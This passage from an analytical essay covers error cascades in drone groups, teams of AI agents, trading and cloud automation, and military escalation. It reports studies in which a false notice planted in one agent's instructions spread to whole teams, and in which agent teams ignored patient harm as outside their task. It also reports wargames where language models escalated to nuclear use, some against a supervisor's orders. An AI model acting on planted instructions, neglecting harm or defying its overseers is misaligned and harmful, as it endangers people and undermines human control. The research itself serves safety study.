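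The bill's most useful provision may be the requirement that, for five years, commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would give them some independent information, but only if the source does not contain the same error. A check against the hand-maintained database behind the Minab strike would have satisfied the bill and still confirmed the wrong target. The bill also exempts missile defence, which is understandable when a crew has a minute to respond, but this means the requirement would not apply to the systems involved in the Patriot shootdowns.

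## How failures spread in drone groups and teams of AI agents

An operator who has a minute to check each recommendation cannot also steer 30 drones, so drones in a group have to get their movement instructions from a central computer or from each other. Teams of language-model agents divide their work similarly. One member's output becomes another's input, and how far a mistake spreads depends largely on which members use which others' output.

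### Ways to control a drone group

Under central control, a ground station collects every drone's position and sends each one its route. A drone with a failing engine does little harm to the others, because the station can plan around it. A drone that reports a false position is more dangerous, since the station may send another drone through the airspace it actually occupies. A drone that loses its radio link falls back on a stored instruction, such as hovering, returning home or carrying on alone. If the station fails, every drone has to fall back on its stored instruction at the same time.

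In a leader-follower group, one drone flies the route and the others hold a set distance and direction from it or from another follower. A fault in the leader can therefore affect the whole group, while a fault in a follower affects only the drones that take their position from it. If false satellite signals shift the leader's estimate of its own position by 200 metres, the followers stay in formation and the whole group flies 200 metres off course. The spacing between the drones remains correct, so it doesn't reveal the error.

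If each drone follows the one ahead, a single lost link cuts off every drone behind it. Small errors can also grow along the line. If every drone overcorrects by 10 percent, a spacing error of 1 metre becomes about 2.6 metres ten drones later (1.1¹⁰), much as failures multiply when the branching ratio is above 1.

Drones can also work as a group without a leader, with each one following local rules such as staying 20 metres from its nearest neighbours and matching their speed. They share estimates of things that no single drone can measure well, such as the position of a distant ship. Losing one drone matters little, but a lost link may split the group into two parts that settle on different estimates. The main weakness is that every drone gives weight to its neighbours' reports, including false ones.

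### Five drones and one wrong value

Suppose five drones estimate how far a ship is from a buoy, and the true distance is 100 metres. Four of them start with estimates of 98, 99, 101 and 102 metres. The fifth has a broken sensor and reports 200 in every round, whatever the others tell it. In each round, the four working drones replace their estimates with the average of all five values:

| Round | Estimates of the four working drones | Report of the faulty drone |
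|---|---|---|
| Start | 98, 99, 101 and 102 m | 200 m |
| 1 | 120 m each | 200 m |
| 2 | 136 m each | 200 m |
| 3 | 149 m each | 200 m |
| 10 | 189 m each | 200 m |

The gap to 200 shrinks by a fifth in every round, so the working drones end up with the faulty drone's value. The faulty drone is in effect their leader, although nobody gave it that role. The four working drones have identical values from the first round on, so a monitor that looked for disagreement among them would find none while they drifted. With fewer links, the drones drift more slowly but still end up at the same value. In a ring where each drone receives values from only its two neighbours, the gap eventually shrinks by about 13 percent a round.

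Resilient averaging prevents this by discarding extreme values before averaging. If each working drone discards the highest and lowest of the five values, it drops 200 and 98 in the first round and averages the other three to get 100.7. The working drones then stay at 100.7 because they discard the 200 every round. To tolerate *f* faulty members, each drone discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values.

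The method needs enough links to work. In the ring, each drone has only three values, its own and two others, so discarding the highest and lowest leaves only the middle one. If the drones sit in the order listed, the four working ones settle at 99, 99, 101 and 102 and never agree, though they stay close to the truth. Links can spread an error, but they also supply the values a drone needs to reject it. Networks of AI agents seem to involve a similar balance. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors and still pass on useful information.

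A faulty drone may also send conflicting messages to different neighbours. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee that the working ones agree when *f* members are faulty in arbitrary ways. Tolerating one faulty drone therefore takes four drones, and tolerating two takes seven. In a group of three, suppose drone A tells B to turn north, and C tells B that A's order was south. B cannot determine whether A gave two different orders or C is misreporting, because it receives the same messages in both cases. With a fourth drone, the working drones can compare what A told each of them and follow the majority.

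Digital signatures lower this requirement because C can no longer alter A's order without detection. But a signature only proves who sent a value, so the drone with the broken sensor could still validly sign its reading of 200 metres. Agreement doesn't make a value true either. If false satellite signals mislead four drones and the fifth navigates correctly by camera, resilient averaging discards the only correct value.

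### Failures at sea and over Ukraine

The US Navy tested groups of small unmanned boats off California in 2025, and several tests went wrong. In May it tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Crews worked through the night and towed boats until 9 a.m. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless someone immediately corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril called the failures reported in a separate Reuters investigation of its drones "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

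On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a preliminary finding that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it.

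In July, one drone boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes this as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and one in June both combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

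A boat alone on open water can sensibly stop when it develops a fault, but in a group a stopped boat is an obstacle to the others. The idle boats in May also became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. A safety rule that works for one unit therefore has to be tested with other units moving nearby.

Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that a global outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen unmanned boats drifting and stopped operations for almost an hour. In tests that April, Starlink had already struggled with the amount of data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A link that works in a test with one drone may therefore fail when ten share it.

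In Ukraine, the enemy often jams the radio link between drone and pilot. The British defence institute RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. A jammer can cut off every drone within range that uses the affected frequencies. But most pilots fly a single drone, so losing one does not normally bring down another. Relay drones are an exception. They pass radio signals to drones further away, which lose contact when the relay goes down. Both armies now also guide drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect.

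| Incident | Origin | Did it spread between units? |
|---|---|---|
| Boats and flying drones, April 2025 | Overloaded link | Unclear, but the units shared limited capacity |
| Launch of 30 boats, May | Software | No sign that one boat stopped another |
| Boat under tow, June | Unintended command, source unconfirmed | Yes, to the crewed support boat |
| Collision, July | Software and human error | Yes, to one other boat |
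| Two dozen boats, August | Lost link | No, all the boats lost the same link |
| Jamming in Ukraine | Enemy action | Usually not, except through relay drones |

Common-cause failures therefore stopped far more drones in these cases than cascades did. Each of the two accidents that spread reached only one other boat. No public report describes a false estimate spreading through a drone group in service the way one does in the five-drone example. This may be because few groups depend on shared estimates so far.

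Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the benefits of a cheap satellite service that works almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable if the drones can still do something useful during an outage, as those in Operation Spiderweb could, but harder to justify if they are boats that can only drift, especially within range of an enemy.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

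AI agents in a team send each other text instead of positions, but their teams are structured similarly to drone groups. A central agent may give orders to workers, each agent may pass its work to the next in a chain, or all of them may share one conversation.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false notice in teams of AI agents built with six popular software frameworks. They put the notice, a plausible but outdated message about a move to a new data source, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even though some teams included a reviewer. The error spread one agent at a time when agents worked in a chain, but reached nearly all of them within three message steps when they shared a conversation.

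In teams with a central agent, all the agents adopted the error when it began with the central one. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in another, because the central agent usually did not pass it on.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts an error from another agent's message, and δ the probability that an agent drops an error in a given round. An error grows at first if:

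βρ > δ

Here ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If five agents all hear each other, ρ is 4. For teams with a shared conversation, the fitted values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ, so for five such agents βρ would be about 1.5, or 60 times δ. The ratio βρ/δ works much like a branching ratio. However, ρ is zero in a strictly one-way chain, so the rule predicts no growth even though an error can still travel to the end.

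These infection rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the notice was part of the models' instructions, which developers train them to follow. In another test by Xie and colleagues, a bare false claim sent in an ordinary message affected the final product in less than 12 percent of runs for most combinations of framework and task.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which one agent in each team was made to produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in teams with a supervising agent, 10.5 percent in teams of equals and 23.7 percent in chains. The supervisor could compare several agents' answers to the same task, which the next agent in a chain cannot do. These results seem to be stronger evidence for central control, but the faulty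 agent in the supervised teams was always a worker, so the experiment did not test the case that Xie and colleagues found most dangerous. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old now.

The input that agents share can matter more than how they are connected. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested three open models in six team structures. An error given to a single agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. As with the Starlink outage, a fault in the shared source did more damage, and the same kind of error in the input that all the agents shared reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points. In one team where every agent was connected to every other, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent.

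Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent changed an error it received, then combined these measurements along the paths between agents to predict how strongly an error would affect the final answer. The predicted ranking of situations had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. The approach resembles the matrix of failure types that researchers use for power grids. When the experimenters disabled one agent, the method also identified it as the source of the fault 77 percent of the time, while picking the agent whose output had changed most succeeded 43 percent of the time. The second method often picks an agent that merely received bad work from another agent.

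*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared team structures in 260 configurations. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them. But if agents make independent errors and any error spoils the result, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would then require at least 18 agents, so in a smaller team it must measure something else. The 2025 paper's measure of error growth in the agents' recorded work also had no clear relation by itself to performance.

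Better models may not solve the problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models produce more persuasive explanations, so other agents defer to them and correct them less. But better models may make a team unnecessary. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* identifies a level of single-agent performance above which adding agents is unlikely to help.

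### When every agent leaves safety to another

A team can also do harm without passing on a false statement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

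With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for the two less capable models. This pattern did not hold in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another kind of team.

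Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to notice that it would harm patients. Those that did notice were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated the problem as outside their assignment. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

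The AI model that labelled these behaviours was given each run's result beforehand, which could have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence for each label. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a weaker explanation for that task than for the other, where it is well supported.

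Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and even reviews focused on safety. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. This is surprising because US aircraft carriers seem to do well with a similar rule, although sailors learn it over years of training and the agents received it in a prompt.

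The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. With both measures, the sepsis teams returned to the single-agent level with every model. In the recommender task, one model still fell 8 points short of that level. A similar combination worked best when Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

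### What carries over to military teams

None of these experiments involved a weapon, a sensor or an enemy, and nobody had to decide within a minute. The agents also shared a goal, unlike opposing automated forces. The percentages therefore cannot predict how often an error would spread through a military system. The effects of how a system is structured are more likely to apply to one, since they depend on who receives an output and who can reject it.

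The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' test resembles the old database entry behind the Minab strike. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that if several agents prepared a target file from one such database, its errors would do more harm than a mistake by a single agent.

A targeting chain may also be poorly suited to a team of agents. Kim and Liu (2026) report in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* that teams did much better than single agents on tasks that could be split into parallel parts, but worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. A team could divide up a search of 50 satellite images, but identifying an object, checking its surroundings and choosing a weapon mostly have to be done in sequence.

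The finding about responsibility closely resembles what happened aboard the Gettysburg and the ships around it, where people knew of separate faults but nobody added up the risk. A safety lead might have done so. But the lead in the sepsis experiment could run the program on patients whose diagnoses were known, see which cases it missed and try again. Someone checking a target list before a strike doesn't have known answers to compare it with, so they would need independent information about the targets and the authority to hold up the list while collecting it.

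## When separate automated systems react to each other

The agents in the sepsis experiment belonged to one team, but automated systems with different owners can also affect each other, even when nobody has planned a connection between them. System A acts, system B detects the action and responds, and A then responds to B. In such a feedback loop, the gain is the size of each response divided by the size of the signal that provoked it. As with the branching ratio, the threshold is 1:

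| Gain per exchange | Start | After 5 exchanges | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other's program set its price slightly below the first's. Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, and one reached $23.7 million before someone intervened. Either rule would have produced a stable price against a competitor whose price was fixed.

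The sellers had weeks to notice, but a faster loop leaves less time. With a gain of 1.2, a response grows a hundredfold in 26 exchanges. That takes 26 hours at one exchange an hour, 26 minutes at one a minute and 26 seconds at one a second. Suppose a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice the loop and stop it. At one exchange an hour, she will probably stop it before the next one. At one a minute, the response will have grown sixfold. At one a second, there will have been 600 exchanges, and the loop will have reached some limit, such as the supply of money or ammunition, long before she stops it.

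### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In Eastern time, the main events were:

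1. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them on. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.
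3. Shortly before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28 buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's computer automatically paused trading for five seconds.
5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

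Under the 9 percent rule, if each contract the program sold changed hands ten times within a minute, it would add ten contracts to the volume and lead the program to sell 0.9 more, a gain of 0.9. The loop would sustain itself once the gain passed 1, at about 11 trades per contract. The official account has no measurement of trades per contract, but traders who pass 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds could plausibly exceed 11 for a short time.

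The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By then buyers had returned, so it was selling into a rising market. The program's rule was dangerous only when combined with other traders' behavior.

Investigators agree on much of this sequence but not on its causes. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) found that his main spoofing program accounted for 20 to 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders for about two hours, and that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao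 had admitted the findings and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

But Sarao had turned off the main program at 2:40, about five minutes before the pause, though he kept placing some false orders by hand. The order came from a settlement, so no trial tested how much he had contributed. UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016) describes a study by Eric Aldrich, Greg Laughlin and a Stanford colleague. Aldrich and Laughlin accept that Sarao was spoofing but argue that the crash could have happened without him. They agree with the regulators that nervous markets and the fund's large sale helped trigger it. They also found that reports of trades arrived up to 90 seconds late, so some traders may have been reacting to old prices.

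Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in high-frequency traders' trading pattern as prices fell, contrary to a popular explanation that these traders had begun to behave differently. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The market had too little capacity to absorb a sale of this size, even if every program worked as usual. Sarao may still have made matters worse, since his orders could have discouraged buyers before the loop began.

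### Old code at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The router was designed to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, but did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

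Seven years later, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When orders with this setting reached that server, the old function started. Without the counter, it did not register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

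Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The Flash Crash depended on a growing exchange between separate systems, whereas Knight's loss happened because feedback was missing within one system. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. A weapon system that never received confirmation of a hit could similarly keep firing at a target it had already destroyed. Knight's attempted repair also shows how people in a hurry can add to a cascade, although each removal of the new code probably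 seemed like a return to a safe state.

### Two conflicting processes at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many of its services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that other AWS services depend on.

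One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans that matched the database's address to working equipment. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that one could continue if another failed. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then replaced the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the database with no address.

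Each Enactor followed its own rules, but the delayed one relied on a check that was out of date. The extra Enactors, added for reliability, also made the conflict possible. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 am, after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The recovery then overloaded other services. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a kind of lease on each one every few minutes, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all. The queue was so long that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am they limited new work and restarted some of the managing computers, and by 5:28 all the leases were restored.

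Next, a backlog of network settings built up. AWS put new servers into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment. The checks removed the equipment from service, then restored it when the next check succeeded. This switching added to the load on the checking system, which slowed down and caused more capacity to drop out. Engineers stopped this cycle at 9:36 by turning off the automatic removal. Most services had recovered by that afternoon, about 12 hours after the database did, but AWS did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning.

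All these systems had the same owner, whose engineers could see both sides of the conflict and turn off either one, yet they still needed most of a day. Opposing armed forces would not have that access to each other's software.

None of the three official accounts attributes the failure to a learned component or a language model, so they are evidence about automation in general. The Flash Crash shows how systems with different owners can amplify each other, and the other two cases show how missing feedback and conflicting processes can cause failures inside one company.

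### The flash-war argument

Scharre warned in 2016 that a failure of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation in a crisis. He and others have since used the term "flash war" for a conflict in which opposing automated forces escalate before leaders can intervene.

Suppose two rival navies keep drone boats in the same strait. One navy's boats point a targeting radar at any unknown vessel that comes within two kilometres. The other navy's boats respond to a targeting radar by jamming it and calling for support. The first navy's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and opens fire. This could take less than a minute. Neither system has malfunctioned, so an officer who watches only her own boats would see nothing wrong before the first shot.

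A small part of this pattern occurred between forces on the same side in 2003, when a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. A person decided to fire, and the exchange went no further. There is no known case of two opposing automated forces escalating through several steps in response to each other, so the argument that a flash war could happen still rests on analogy.

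*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, treats accidental conflict between automated systems as the greatest risk of military AI. Eckersley notes that financial markets and computer networks can usually recover from a cascade, while a force that has fired on the wrong target may not be able to. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades, but a missile strike can't be undone.

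### How well the market comparison holds

An exchange can halt trading for every participant at once, but no institution could impose a similar pause on two armed forces. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, whose computer could stop it for everyone. The pause covered only the E-mini, however, and between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from where those securities had started. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules to pause trading in a volatile share on every US market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

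A trading program can also stop trading with little risk to its owner. Many did so on 6 May, which protected the firms but worsened the crash. But a drone boat that stops responding during a confrontation may be destroyed, so its designers have a reason to make it keep responding.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while US forces in the war with Iran, aided by AI, struck one target every four minutes on average over the first 38 days. Ships and aircraft need time to move, launchers run out of missiles, and governments can forbid some responses. In the false alarm of 1979, people had time to check before anyone retaliated. A force may also back down when it meets resistance, which is the aim of deterrence and gives a gain below 1.

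These checks are weakest when the defender has the least time to react. A ship's missile defence may have to respond within a minute, and electronic jamming or cyberattacks can take effect in less than a second. The more likely danger is therefore a brief exchange of fire between a few units that kills people before any commander understands what is happening. Leaders would then have time to decide what to do next, and whether the incident became a war would still depend mostly on them, but they would be deciding under public pressure and with an incomplete account of who fired first.

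### Language models in wargames

Researchers can test how strongly a language model responds to a threat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of several simulated countries and chose from actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

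Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that are several generations old, but newer models still have the problem. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2025 study of 12 models found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

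The main results from 2026 come from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

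At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), but full strategic attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, a pattern that would keep a feedback loop growing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

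The result is worrying, but the 95 percent is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. With only 21 games among three models, small changes to the rules could have had a large effect. The scenarios were severe from the start, and a model that recognises it is playing a game may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary playing pieces. No human team played the same scenarios for comparison. The models also took turns and wrote out their reasoning, so the games tested judgement under pressure, not the speed of automated exchanges. No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, so the experiment is more relevant to models used for advice. An officer who asks such a model for options might receive a list that leaves out retreat.

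*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This is useful because a model that escalates in a crisis may still negotiate sensibly before one.

### Communication channels and agreed rules

Confidence-building measures are steps rival states take to reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without necessarily limiting their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI because countries are still working out how they want to use it. They suggest confidence-building measures as a more realistic start. Eckersley proposed that militaries hold direct talks, fund research into how feedback loops could arise between their systems, and agree on protocols to prevent them.

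In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their manoeuvres. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. They also suggested marking such vehicles clearly and keeping them out of certain areas.

A hotline helps only if people can use it faster than the systems escalate. If the systems exchange responses once a minute and each exchange is 1.2 times as strong as the last, a call that takes ten minutes to arrange would come after a sixfold escalation. Rules built into the systems beforehand could do more. If both sides had to wait ten minutes before any response stronger than the last, 26 exchanges would take over four hours. Such a delay would be unacceptable for missile defence, but often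 acceptable for patrols and surveillance drones.

Eckersley is too optimistic in calling cooperation the "dominant" strategy for all sides. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, but waiting is not a navy's best option if its rival shoots first. Both sides have an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but each needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping the agreement.

Agreements that limit software are hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors once used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows how an AI system will behave. Rules about visible conduct should be easier to check, because a ship can record whether a drone came too close or aimed a targeting radar at it. Such rules would let each side keep its software secret, but a rival could learn to operate just inside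 the limits.

Governments have so far made mostly general commitments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, Pete Hegseth announced that the United States and China would set up channels between their militaries. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. None of these steps covers how one side's automated systems should respond to the other's.

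New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads, also expired that month. It did not cover AI, but it had given the two militaries regular practice in exchanging data and notifications, which they would also need to do under any agreement on automated forces.

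## Why testing and hazard analysis miss dangerous combinations

An armed force has full access to its own software, unlike its rival's, but it cannot test every way the parts might affect each other. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At one test a minute, testing every pair would take about three and a half days, and testing every group of three would take about 16 weeks. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent, such as fog, jamming or a friendly aircraft nearby, combine in 1,024 ways, so testing every group of three under every combination of conditions would take about 315 years.

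These figures overstate the testing needed, because one test can cover many combinations. Ten on-off settings have 960 three-way combinations of values, and 13 well-chosen tests cover them all. Rick Kuhn and colleagues found in 2004 that 67 percent of the failures in a NASA database system depended on a single setting, 93 percent on at most two and 98 percent on at most three. Testing pairs and triples is therefore a good use of time.

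Testers can only combine settings they know about and can control. A tester in the 1980s might have checked how Aegis renumbered tracks, but would probably not have added the stray IFF code and the reused track number that the Vincennes encountered. Timing adds more combinations to test. AWS's database lost its address only because one program was delayed at a particular moment.

### What a clean test record proves

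Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of a wrongful engagement in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to the rule of three, if a system passes *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 82 years at 100 a day. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to show the same rate.

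In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. At that rate, a test with 5,000 friendly flights, far more than any army could afford, would have had a 78 percent chance of ending without a shootdown.

The trials also have to be representative. If a weapon fails in one of every ten engagements in fog and never in clear weather, and fog affects one engagement in 1,000, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Three million trials in clear weather would all succeed, and the tester would report a failure rate a hundred times too low.

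In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend. A common target for aircraft controls is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs, because showing that their failures are independent would take an equally long test. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs, supports this caution.

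Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no other information and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. Engineers also have other evidence, such as how carefully a team worked, how its earlier products performed and what it has proved about the code. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this evidence helps but cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification can be incomplete. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, and the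 lander was still lost. For a learned classifier, nobody can write a full specification of what a hostile drone looks like in an image.

Testing is still useful. Three thousand trials will very probably expose a fault that occurs once in 100 engagements, and most weapons don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. The limits of testing matter most when an error is unlikely in any one decision but the system makes a great many decisions, as when air defences monitor friendly aircraft all day.

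### Updates, new places and enemies

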